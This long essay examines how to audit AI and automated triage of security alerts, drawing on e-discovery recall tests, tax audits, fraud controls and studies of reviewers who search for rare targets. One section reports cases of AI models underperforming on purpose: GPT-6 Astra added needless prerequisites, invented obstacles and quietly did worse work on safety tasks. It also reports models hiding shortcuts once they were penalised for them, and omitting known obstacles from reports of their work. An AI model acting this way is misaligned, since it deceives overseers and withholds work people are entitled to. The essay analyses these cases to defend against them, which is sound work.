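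Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five gave mixed results. In two runs, the model closed 43% and 70% of the unseen attacks, compared with 57% and 68% under the original penalty. Canale attributes this partly to the training method, which generates several answers to the same alert and scores each one relative to the others. Suppose half the answers close an attack and half send it to review. Under the original reward they score −1 and 0.5, each 0.75 from the average. With the larger penalty they score −5 and 0.5, each 2.75 from the average. The method divides each answer's difference from the average by that distance, so the scores become −1 and +1 in both cases. It could cancel a cost ratio of 100 to 1 in the same way.

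When training covered every attack type in the test, however, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. Most of the alerts also produced no learning, because all the sampled answers to each one received the same score. Canale therefore treats the role of the reward as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible, given which behavior is rewarded.

The simplest protection in these experiments was a fixed rule limiting what the model could decide. In Canale's complete system, alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts, and the model can close the rest only if it states at least 90% confidence. On three simulated networks, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, saving about two hours. It missed four attacks on three new networks.

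The confidence requirement had no effect on the small trained models, because they stated 90% confidence in every answer. One of them missed 15 of the 25 attacks. The requirement also can't help with attacks that never raise an alert. The complete system found 88% of attacks of the types its detection rules were tuned on and 17% of attacks of other types.

### Cutting corners without saying so

An agent might also skip part of an investigation and write a report that hides the gap. The best evidence that current models sometimes do this comes from other tasks. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on safety research without telling the researchers. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra added unnecessary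 prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behavior as misalignment in most of these sessions.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the other. The gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points after OpenAI excluded all cases where Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety work, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

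IT之家 reports that a grader used during training sometimes scored covert underperformance above both open refusal and complete work, although OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the behavior. A triage grader that checks only the verdict and the written reasons has a similar weakness. Because nearly all alerts are benign, an agent that closes each one after a single careless search would almost always get full marks.

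The ethical doubts probably apply less to triage, because an ordinary login alert gives a model little reason to object. Alerts that require studying attack code might be an exception. In one of OpenAI's cases, Astra narrowed an analysis of how to exploit software flaws without clearly explaining why. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap between the two kinds of task by half. In triage, caution should normally lead an agent to escalate, but the wider gap is a reason to test instructions like AIDA's on each new model.

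IT之家 reports that in 0.25% of safety-related tasks in OpenAI's internal use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to help less without saying so. If a triage agent did this with a random 0.25% of the worked example's alerts, it would neglect 25 alerts a day, including one genuine alert about every 40 days. With a miss rate of 3.1%, AIDA would miss a genuine alert about every three days through ordinary errors. Ordinary errors are therefore the bigger problem on present evidence, although the 0.25% excludes cases where the reasoning didn't reveal the decision.

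Google's experience suggests that punishing an agent for admitting to shortcuts can make them harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A center that marked down every report admitting to an empty search might likewise get fewer admissions without better searches.

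This problem persists in newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. In triage, the omitted obstacle could be a failed search or a missing log file. AIDA has a sensible defense because ordinary software, not the model, records each search and its result. An auditor can compare that record with the agent's reasons instead of relying on the agent to mention what went wrong.

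There seems to be no published experiment on whether triage agents hide how little they investigated. Canale found that none of the untrained models' answers cited an event missing from the evidence, so invented evidence doesn't explain why those models closed so many attacks. But an agent can cite only real events and still not disclose that it skipped a search. Researchers could test for this with OpenAI's paired design by giving an agent the same alerts under two job descriptions, one stressing a short queue and the other stressing catching attacks, and comparing the logged searches with what the agent reports.

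## Field records from document review, tax audits and fraud control

American lawyers have argued for years about how to check a suppressed pool. In discovery, each side of a US lawsuit can require the other to hand over relevant documents. A large company may hold millions of emails, so its lawyers run keyword searches or use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software ranks documents by likely relevance and learns from the lawyers' decisions. Lawyers call the documents left behind the null set, which is slightly broader than a suppressed pool because it includes documents that a person read and rejected. In an elusion test, reviewers check a random sample from the null set, and the elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant.

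The party doing the filtering often has a reason to miss things. Lewis, Yang and Frieder note in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) that a litigant who must hand over 80% of the relevant documents does not prefer to hand over 90%.

In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the parties disagreed over whether to test the null set at all. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of it, while the defendants offered to discuss further searches if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that documents were missing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required the sample, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018). This seems right, since the plaintiffs would have had trouble forming a reasonable belief about documents they had never seen.

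### What goes into the recall figure

A court order signed by magistrate judge Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, sets out a procedure for checking a technology-assisted review (TAR). After the review, the party draws 500 documents that the review marked relevant, 500 that a person rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded unread. A lawyer who knows the case then judges all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from, which prevents the lawyer from just confirming the earlier decisions.

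Suppose the three piles hold 100,000, 100,000 and 800,000 documents, and the lawyer finds 450, 10 and 20 relevant documents in the samples from them. Scaling up gives 90,000 relevant documents found, 2,000 wrongly rejected and 8,000 never read, so estimated recall is 90%. The check covers 0.3% of the collection. Sampling error in the unread pile alone means recall could be anywhere from about 86% to 93%.

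This works because a tenth of the documents are relevant. In the worked example, 2,000 random checks on one day's 9,500 closed alerts would take 333 hours and still have a 62% chance of finding neither of the two missed attacks.

Gilbert's order treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, which in the worked example would mean two or three missed attacks a day. But recall alone doesn't establish that a review was adequate or inadequate, because the parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or repeat what the review had already found. People who have read the missed documents make that judgment of severity, and most of the tail-focused metrics used for alerts include nothing comparable.

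The choice of denominator caused a larger dispute in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* (2021), where Francis, a court-appointed special master, reviewed the plans of five chemical companies. The companies had collected more than 10 million documents and proposed to stop reviewing at an estimated recall of 70%. In Francis's example of their method, a set of 100,000 documents appears to contain 3,000 relevant ones, so reviewers pause after finding 2,100. By then they have read 70,000 documents, and 5% of a sample from the other 30,000 is relevant. That implies 1,500 missed documents and a recall of 2,100 / 3,600, or 58%, so the review resumes. With a sample of about 2,400, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 63%.

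The companies' formula left out relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected and those that keyword searches had removed before TAR began. The plaintiffs wanted to count both. If keywords had removed 200,000 documents in Francis's example and 1% of those were relevant, recall would fall from 58% to 38%. Francis recommended denying both sides' motions. He considered the companies' methods unreasonable in critical respects but thought the companies should remain free to propose better ones.

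### An elusion rate of 0.08%

A low elusion rate can still leave many relevant documents in a large null set. Favro describes an example in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a July 2023 special master's order in a patent dispute over neck fans. Deal Genius produced 54 documents from a set of keyword searches, then sampled 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents in the null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The null set later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

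Deal Genius had already produced well over 2,000 other documents in the case. But 530 misses would mean a recall of about 9% if we count only the 54 documents from this round.

The opposing company then proposed one more search, which added two people's names to an earlier query. It returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the random sample. Partly for this reason, Favro doubted the test and called the elusion rate potentially "misleading". The doubt about the rate is fair, but the absence of these documents from the sample is weak evidence for it, because a properly drawn sample of that size would miss all 28 about 90% of the time. Favro's other reason is stronger. Deal Genius had loaded entire mailboxes, including years outside the scope of the case, and the irrelevant email lowered the elusion rate without changing how many relevant documents were missing.

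The extra search found 14 times as many relevant documents as the random sample and took about 1% as much reading. It worked because the opponent knew whom to look for. A security center can similarly search its closed alerts for signs of a newly reported attack, although this gives no estimate of what else is missing.

False positives also take up reviewers' time. United Airlines produced more than 3.5 million documents after a TAR review in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018). The plaintiffs said that only about 600,000, or 17%, were responsive. They had 70 attorneys reading the airlines' documents and still asked for six more months. Delta, the other defendant, assumed a review speed of three documents a minute, which the plaintiffs called preposterous. Even at that speed, the 2.9 million unresponsive documents would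 take about 16,000 hours. The court granted the extension. eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Plaintiffs Granted Discovery Extension Due to Defendant's TAR Review Glitch* quotes its finding that the production "varied greatly from the control set" in recall and precision, so United's test sample had been a poor guide to what the plaintiffs received.

### Deciding when to stop

Reviews commonly stop as soon as estimated recall reaches the goal. Lewis and colleagues show that true recall then falls short of the goal on average. Suppose the goal is 50% recall and lawyers have set aside ten random relevant documents as a test sample. The review stops when it has found five of them. Because the ten fall at random places in the order in which relevant documents are found, the fifth lies on average 5/11 of the way through, so recall at that point averages about 45%. Repeated elusion tests have the same bias,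 because a review that keeps testing until it passes tends to stop on a lucky sample. Gilbert's order and the chemical companies' plan both allow for repeated testing.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* solves this by fixing the stopping point in advance, using the same order-statistic calculation that sets a threshold for a recall floor. One team draws random documents until it has a chosen number of relevant ones. A different team does the main review and stops once it has found a set number of those same documents. The table gives some combinations of the two numbers that guarantee at least 80% recall with 95% confidence.

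| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Estimated recall at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 129 | 111 | 86% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

With a sample of 14 documents, the review has to find all of them, because a review with 80% recall would do so only 4.4% of the time. The guarantee is the same in every row, but a small sample usually makes the review continue much longer than it needs to.

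Lewis and colleagues replayed reviews of about 161,000 documents and counted how many document reviews each one required. In one category, about 3% of the documents were relevant, so collecting 14 relevant examples takes roughly 470 random documents, and collecting 129 takes about 4,300. But in the worst of 100 trials with the smaller sample, one of the 14 was ranked so low that the review ran through 759 of its 805 batches, for a total of 152,324 document reviews. The larger sample required the fewest reviews in the worst case of any size they tried. In another category, the worst case with 14 examples required 14 times as many reviews as the worst case with 30.

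A larger sample isn't always better, however. A sample of 21 relevant documents was usually worse than one of 14, because the review still had to find all of them, whereas with 22 it could miss one. In a category where only 0.24% of documents were relevant, the minimum sample was the cheapest, since finding each relevant example required reading about 410 irrelevant documents.

Genuine alerts are even rarer, at 0.1% in the worked example, so finding 14 by random draws would take about 14,000 reviews, or 2,300 hours, and finding 30 would take 5,000 hours. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), by the same three researchers, gives 38,500 documents as the average sample needed to estimate recall when 1% are relevant, and calls this prohibitively expensive in many settings.

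### Screening research papers

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, often to guide medical treatment. Researchers may have to screen thousands of titles and abstracts to find a few dozen relevant papers. Software can put the papers most likely to be relevant first, but researchers still have to decide when to stop screening.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, propose a test for that decision. The researchers read papers in the software's order for a while, then switch to random draws from the unread pile. They work out the smallest number of relevant papers, K, that the pile could have held at the switch if recall were still below target:

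K = (relevant papers found so far / target recall) − relevant papers found before the switch + 1, rounded down

They then calculate the chance of drawing so few relevant papers if the pile held K of them. They can stop when that chance falls below 5%.

In one of the test datasets, 47 of 5,999 papers were relevant. With the software, researchers would have found 45 of the 47 (96%) after screening 970 papers, but they wouldn't know how many remained. With a target of 95%, K is 45 / 0.95 − 45 + 1, which rounds down to 3. To rule out three relevant papers among the remaining 5,029, they would have to draw about 3,180 at random and find none, which would reduce the work saved from 84% to 31%. The saving would probably be even smaller, because two relevant papers did remain, and there is an 86% chance that the sample would include at least one of them and have to be extended.

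The test needs far fewer draws when relevant papers are more common. In another dataset, K was 13 among 3,369 unread papers, and about 690 clean draws would be enough.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen ran each stopping rule 100 times on each of 21 datasets, with a target of 95% recall.

| Stopping rule | Average work saved | Runs that missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of the unread pile | 15% | 3.3% |
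| Same test, treating the latest papers read as the sample | 17% | 1.0% |
| Stop after 50 irrelevant papers in a row | 41% | 39% |

Stopping after 50 irrelevant papers saved more than twice as much work but failed in two out of five runs. A fourth rule, which estimates the number of relevant papers from a random sample at the start, missed the target in 40% of runs and most often saved nothing. The chemical companies planned to use the same kind of early estimate to decide when to stop, but would then have run an elusion test.

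The second row relies on the assumption that the software's latest picks are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread papers. That was reasonable in these datasets, but it would be less reasonable if a filter ranked a new kind of attack near the bottom. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also acknowledge that they did not formally correct for the bias from repeated testing, which Lewis and colleagues criticize.

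Published reviews often lack any such test. In 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined reviews from three major research organizations and found 96 that had let software exclude papers without a human reading them. Of these, 57 didn't state when or why they stopped screening, and only seven discussed the possible bias. About 70% of the reviews by Cochrane, which specializes in medical evidence, gave no stopping rule, while every environmental review gave one. An earlier paper, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024), had argued that researchers who stop early should at least state their target recall and how confident they are that they reached it.

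Part of the reason may be practical. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* (2025) reports that researchers still don't agree on a stopping rule and that most ready-to-use tools don't include one. It adds that the human decisions used to score these tools probably contain errors, because tired screeners make mistakes and tend to include too many records.

*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (2026) compares the available rules, including several that estimate the number of relevant papers from the ranking model's own scores. These rules need no extra reading, but a relevant paper that the model scores near zero adds almost nothing to the estimate, so they are weakest where a random sample is most useful. This weakness also matters when language models screen papers. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test makes no assumption about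 the software, so it would also work for a language model, and a poor model would only make the reading longer.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long audited some tax returns at random. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, though the number has been falling. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), written partly by IRS staff, explains that ordinary audits examine specific issues in suspicious returns, while random audits are expensive because they go through each return almost line by line.

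The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, recently put at $441 billion before later collections, and to discover new kinds of underpayment. The audits also provide training data for the scoring system that helps select ordinary audits. The IRS uses no results from targeted audits for either the estimate or the scoring model, so the model avoids the selective labels that an alert filter gets when it is trained on its own queue.

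Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and pass over known problems. Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both collect revenue and measure underpayment. They took the random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the true result was known, and used several methods to choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. Bias is how far the average estimate of underpayment was from the truth, and spread is the standard deviation across repetitions.

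| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

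Making a tenth of the audits random reduced revenue by about 5%, which was within the margin of error, while making all of them random reduced it by 71%.

Henderson and colleagues developed adaptive bin sampling, which groups tax returns by predicted underpayment, picks riskier groups more often and then draws a return at random within the chosen group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the weighting described earlier removes the bias. The method recovered 93% as much as pure targeting.

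Henderson and colleagues consider an unbiased estimate essential for public policy, but in this experiment the biased model was usually closer to the truth. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 10% for the model with a tenth of audits random, 15% for fully random audits and 25% for adaptive bin sampling. The argument for the unbiased methods is that a tax authority couldn't know the size of the model's bias. The researchers could calculate it only because they already had every answer. The real program is also about 25 times as large as the simulated one, which would cut the spread of a random sample to roughly 3%.

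Pure targeting also did better here than it might elsewhere. Its mistakes resulted in audits of a fairly varied set of returns, but Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population.

For a security center, the most important number in the table is probably the 53.1%, which means that 47% of random audits found at least $200 in unpaid tax. In the worked example, only one random check in 4,750 finds an attack. Tax audits are good evidence that random review can correct a biased picture at a modest cost, but they give little evidence about whether it can do so when genuine items are very rare.

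Random selection doesn't guarantee correct labels. The IRS adjusts its estimates statistically for underpayment that auditors fail to find, and Henderson and colleagues note that even the line-by-line audits may give a poor picture of the richest taxpayers. One method in their study, which favored returns with uncertain predictions, selected more high-income people for audit than pure targeting did but recovered no more money. Those taxpayers may have owed nothing more, or the auditors may not have found what they owed.

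### Blocked payments and transactions below the threshold

A payment company has the opposite selective-labels problem from a security center. It usually learns that it approved a fraudulent payment because the cardholder complains, but it doesn't learn whether a payment it blocked was honest. To estimate how often it blocks honest payments, the company can let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, as a control group, and see which turn out to be fraudulent.

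Suppose a company blocks 10,000 payments of $100 a day, and 80% of them are fraudulent. Letting a random 1% through would put 100 payments a day in the control group and lose about $8,000 a day to fraud. The cost is stolen money rather than analyst time. After one day, the company could estimate what share of blocked payments are honest to within about eight percentage points, and after 16 days to within two. It could reduce the losses by letting through a larger share of the doubtful payments and a smaller share of the obvious frauds, and it could still make the estimate as long as every payment had some known chance of getting through.

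A control group measures needless blocks, but not frauds that the filter approves and nobody reports. Money laundering largely goes unreported because the people involved have no reason to complain. Banks therefore use below-threshold testing. If a rule raises an alert for customers who deposit more than a certain amount of cash in a week, investigators also examine a sample of customers just under that amount. If many of those cases are suspicious enough to report to the authorities, the threshold is too high.

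Testing just below a threshold takes little effort, because the sample is small and the cases are relatively likely to be suspicious. But it misses suspicious activity further away. A launderer who uses no cash is nowhere near a cash threshold, so this testing would never reveal that the rule misses such launderers. Concentrating random checks near an alert filter's threshold has the same weakness. A bank could cover part of this gap by adding a small uniform sample of all transactions that raised no alert.

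The bank's own investigators also decide what counts as suspicious. If they are lenient, the test passes and the threshold stays where it is. A bank with too few investigators for its existing alerts has little incentive to look for evidence that it needs more.

### Security alerts at Sophos

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a filter that the security company Sophos uses to monitor its customers' networks. In six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them. Its miss rate was 1.36%.

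AACT predicts whether an analyst would put an alert into an investigation. Most of its inputs are recent human decisions, such as how often analysts investigated the same type of alert, or alerts about the same user, over the past day, week and month. It closes an alert when the predicted chance of an investigation falls below a threshold. To measure AACT's misses, Sophos has analysts review a random sample of the alerts AACT would have closed. Sophos stratifies the sample by alert type so that rare types are represented. It also leaves automatically closed alerts out of later training data, so AACT isn't trained on its own decisions.

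These precautions are sensible, and few triage systems have a comparable field record. But Turcotte and colleagues don't give the sample size, so nobody outside Sophos can calculate what share of analysts' time goes to checking or how uncertain the 1.36% figure is.

A rough calculation suggests the check is practical. In the six months of data used to develop AACT, analysts investigated 161,886 of about 1.2 million alerts, or 13%. If AACT missed 1.36% of the alerts worth investigating, it would have wrongly closed about 2,200, or one in every 330 closed alerts. Random checks would therefore find misses about 14 times as often as in the worked example. Turcotte and colleagues describe the miss rate as less than one wrongly closed alert a week for each customer, which still allows up to 26 per customer in six months.

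They add that in all but two cases, the same incident triggered another alert that AACT forwarded. But the count includes only misses that somebody noticed, so it would leave out an intrusion if AACT closed its only alert and nobody sampled that alert.

#### Whose labels define a miss

In these figures, a miss is an alert that AACT closed but a Sophos analyst would have investigated. If an analyst would have dismissed a real attack, closing that alert counts as correct. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because the people who judge the sample come from the same group whose habits AACT learned. The 1.36% is best read as a rate of disagreement with analysts. It could overstate the true miss rate if analysts investigate many harmless alerts, or understate it if they overlook attacks.

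Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that mislabeling is a limitation, and it explains both of the incidents that AACT missed entirely. They say that customers report most wrong labels and that Sophos corrects these before the next round of training, but customers can report only the errors they notice.

Wrong labels also affect AACT before retraining. If analysts dismiss several alerts of one type in a week, the investigation rate for that type falls, and AACT becomes more likely to close the next one. Reviewing the sampled alerts could reverse this, but only if the analysts who see them decide differently from their colleagues.

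New types of alert are a particular concern because AACT sets a type's investigation rate at a customer to zero when it has no history there, the same value it gives to a type that analysts have always dismissed. Other inputs can offset this, including how long ago the customer last had that type of alert and how often analysts investigate it elsewhere. Turcotte and colleagues mention a better default, which would start from a prior estimate. They don't report recall separately for types that were new to a customer, so the overall miss rate could hide poor results on them.

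AACT also receives only the alerts that remain after Sophos applies its earlier filtering rules and removes duplicates. As in the *Diisocyanates* case, the recall figure excludes anything removed at that stage.

Sophos could test the labels with a blind review modeled on the *Broiler Chicken* order. It could mix a few hundred closed alerts with forwarded ones, hide AACT's verdicts and have senior investigators spend an hour on each alert. Reviewing 300 alerts would take 300 hours. By the existing definition, one miss is expected in every 330 closed alerts, so the review would probably find very few. Finding several real attacks among the closed alerts would be strong evidence that analysts' ordinary decisions are the wrong standard.

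## Experiments with people who review queues where genuine items are rare

In all four designs, a genuine item counts as caught once a person sees it. Psychologists have tested that assumption for about twenty years, mostly with pictures. When targets are rare, people often look at a picture that contains one and report finding nothing.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they decided much faster that a display had no tool. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Some misses may also be slips, because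 *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get into the habit of pressing "absent" too quickly. Slips probably matter less for an analyst who spends ten minutes on an alert.

The effect also appears with realistic images. In a 2007 experiment with X-rays of baggage, people missed 20% of the targets when 50% of the bags contained one, and 46% when 2% did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports the same effect in trained screeners.

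*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from ordinary work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the daily work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in daily work, all six found the same seven, and at least one of the six found each of the others. Prevalence wasn't the only difference between the settings, since the radiologists knew that the second was an experiment, but knowing this would more naturally make them less careful there than in the clinic.

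*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

In the experiment closest to alert triage, Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence. At 1%, each person met only about three attacks, so the result depends on pooling data from many people. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which software that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. A triage filter that closes benign alerts instead raises prevalence in its main queue, from 0.1% to about 2% in the worked example, but genuine alerts are rare among the closed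 ones that people check.

### What dilution does to each design

Lowering the threshold or raising the recall floor adds mostly benign alerts to the queue. The table uses the 98% score from the earlier examples. If analysts recognize 70% of the attacks in the shortest queue, they find 6.3 a day. The last column gives the recognition rate they would need to find the same number in a longer queue.

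| Queue | Alerts read a day | Genuine alerts in it | Share genuine | Recognition needed to find 6.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% floor | 440 | 9.0 | 2.0% | 70% |
| 95% floor | 890 | 9.5 | 1.1% | 66% |
| 99% floor | 2,510 | 9.9 | 0.4% | 64% |
| Every alert | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 63% |

Raising the floor from 90% to 99% takes 345 more hours a day, and a fall of just over six points in recognition would cancel the benefit. Such a fall is plausible, since recognition fell by 23 points in the 2005 experiment as tools became 50 times rarer. If the decline is logarithmic, making genuine items five times rarer lowers recognition by nine or ten points, and reviewers would find about 6.0 attacks a day with the 99% floor, compared with 6.3 with the 90% floor. This estimate extrapolates loosely from glances at pictures to ten-minute investigations, and the real loss could be much smaller.

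Under a cost-weighted loss, reviewer error lowers the value of a review. If analysts recognize a share s of the attacks they open, sending them an attack prevents a miss only that share of the time, so the cost ratio r should be replaced with s × r. At 70% recognition, a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 70 to 1, and the threshold for review rises from about 1% to 1.4%. The filter should then send analysts fewer alerts, even though misses are just as harmful.

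*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system in which unreviewed alerts trigger action automatically and analysts recognize 90% of the attacks they review. As review expands from 12% of alerts to all of them, false alarms that lead to action fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. Recognition stays at 90% in the model no matter how rare attacks become, which is probably optimistic.

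Tail-focused metrics have a related gap, because people adjust to how often they see each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The exact figures may not carry over from a game to work. Still, a filter could score 100% on its worst category by forwarding every attack of a new kind, even if analysts then dismissed most of them. A center should therefore count an attack as caught only if an analyst recognized it, and use planted or independently confirmed cases to find the ones analysts missed.

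### Correcting a random audit for reviewer error

Genuine items are rarer in a random sample of closed alerts than in any other queue. In the worked example, 2 in 9,500 closed alerts are genuine, about a hundredth of the share in the main queue.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees treat every audit label as correct. If reviewers recognize a share s of genuine alerts, and a share p of the closed alerts are genuine, each random review produces a find with probability s × p. The number of clean reviews needed for 95% confidence is therefore about

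3 / (s × p)

If reviewers recognize 70% of genuine items, the audit needs about 20,300 clean reviews instead of 14,200. At 50 reviews a day, it takes 407 days instead of 285, which adds about 1,000 hours of work.

The center has to measure s under the conditions of the audit. If it tested reviewers on a set where half the alerts were attacks, it might get 88%, as the radiologists did, and stop after 16,200 reviews. *SIR-Bench*'s figure of 85–90% for analysts under time pressure would give 15,800 to 16,700 reviews, but it wasn't measured on closed alerts. Even in a realistic test, if reviewers find 35 of 50 planted attacks, their true rate could be as low as about 58%, which raises the requirement to nearly 25,000 reviews. If they recognize a new kind of attack as seldom as the game's players found the rarest items, the audit needs about 52,700 reviews, which would take almost three years.

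Reported recall can be high even when analysts miss many of the attacks they review. Suppose the filter forwards eight attacks a day and closes two, and analysts recognize 70% of attacks both in the forwarded items and in a random sample of closed ones. The center would estimate that it found 5.6 attacks and missed 1.4, and would correctly report that 80% of attacks reach a person. But analysts would catch only 5.6 of the ten. If they recognized 50% in the random sample, the estimate of misses would fall to one and reported recall would rise to 85%.

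False alarms in the audit are easier to handle. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of 20,300 benign alerts, rechecking those 200 or so takes 34 hours.

### Seeing the system's verdict

Reviewers who know that software has already closed an alert have another reason to dismiss it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on automation bias, which includes following wrong advice and overlooking problems that the software didn't flag. Explanations can increase over-reliance on the software, but they reduce it when checking its answer is much easier than doing the task alone. Chowdhury and Tanvir say that few studies examine how such signals affect analysts' escalation decisions.

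*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports rare field data. During 14 months in a university's security center, Banstola and colleagues built an AI assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets over the last four months. They reused at least part of its draft text on 98 tickets and changed its verdict on 36, which Banstola and colleagues take as a sign that the analysts weren't trusting it blindly.

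But nearly all the changes were to a less serious verdict. The published counts imply that analysts lowered the assistant's verdict on 34 tickets and raised it on two, both of which the assistant had called uncertain. They closed as benign all 38 tickets that the assistant had called benign. Those tickets may well have been benign, and analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, so the study doesn't measure a miss rate. But it has no example of an analyst catching an attack the assistant had dismissed, which is what a triage center needs its reviewers to do.

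Noticing one error may help reviewers catch others, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked an AI agent's work, some of which contained defects with no visible sign of failure. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, so a center can't rely on reviewers' confidence to find their mistakes.

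*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) uses a design that separates the effect of seeing an AI's verdicts from the effect of a better-sorted queue. It assigned 167 security analysts to triage 25 emails each. One group got the emails in random order with no AI, another got them sorted by the AI's verdicts and could see those verdicts, and a third got the same sorted order with no mention of AI. The AI's precision and recall were both 80%. If that held within each queue, at least five of the 25 emails were malicious, a far higher share than in an audit sample.

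Hiding the verdict from reviewers is worthwhile in an audit, and it can be done without extra reviews. A center could mix its 50 random checks of closed alerts into the main queue of 500 without marking them, as the *Broiler Chicken* order did with documents. About 1.8% of the alerts reviewers see would then be genuine, instead of 0.02% when the checks are reviewed separately. The mixing would help less if analysts could recognize the closed alerts.

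Removing the AI's help would take more of reviewers' time. Relying mostly on analysts' own estimates, Banstola and colleagues report that their assistant saved its main users 30–50% of the time per ticket. If 50 unaided checks take 8 hours and 20 minutes, aided ones might take 4 to 6 hours. A compromise is to show reviewers the evidence the AI collected but withhold its verdict until they have recorded their own. *Trusting the Tool* reports that making people decide first reduces over-reliance. However, the AI would still have chosen which evidence to collect.

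### Planted test items

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in a tenth of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary displays raised detection in the ordinary ones from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms.

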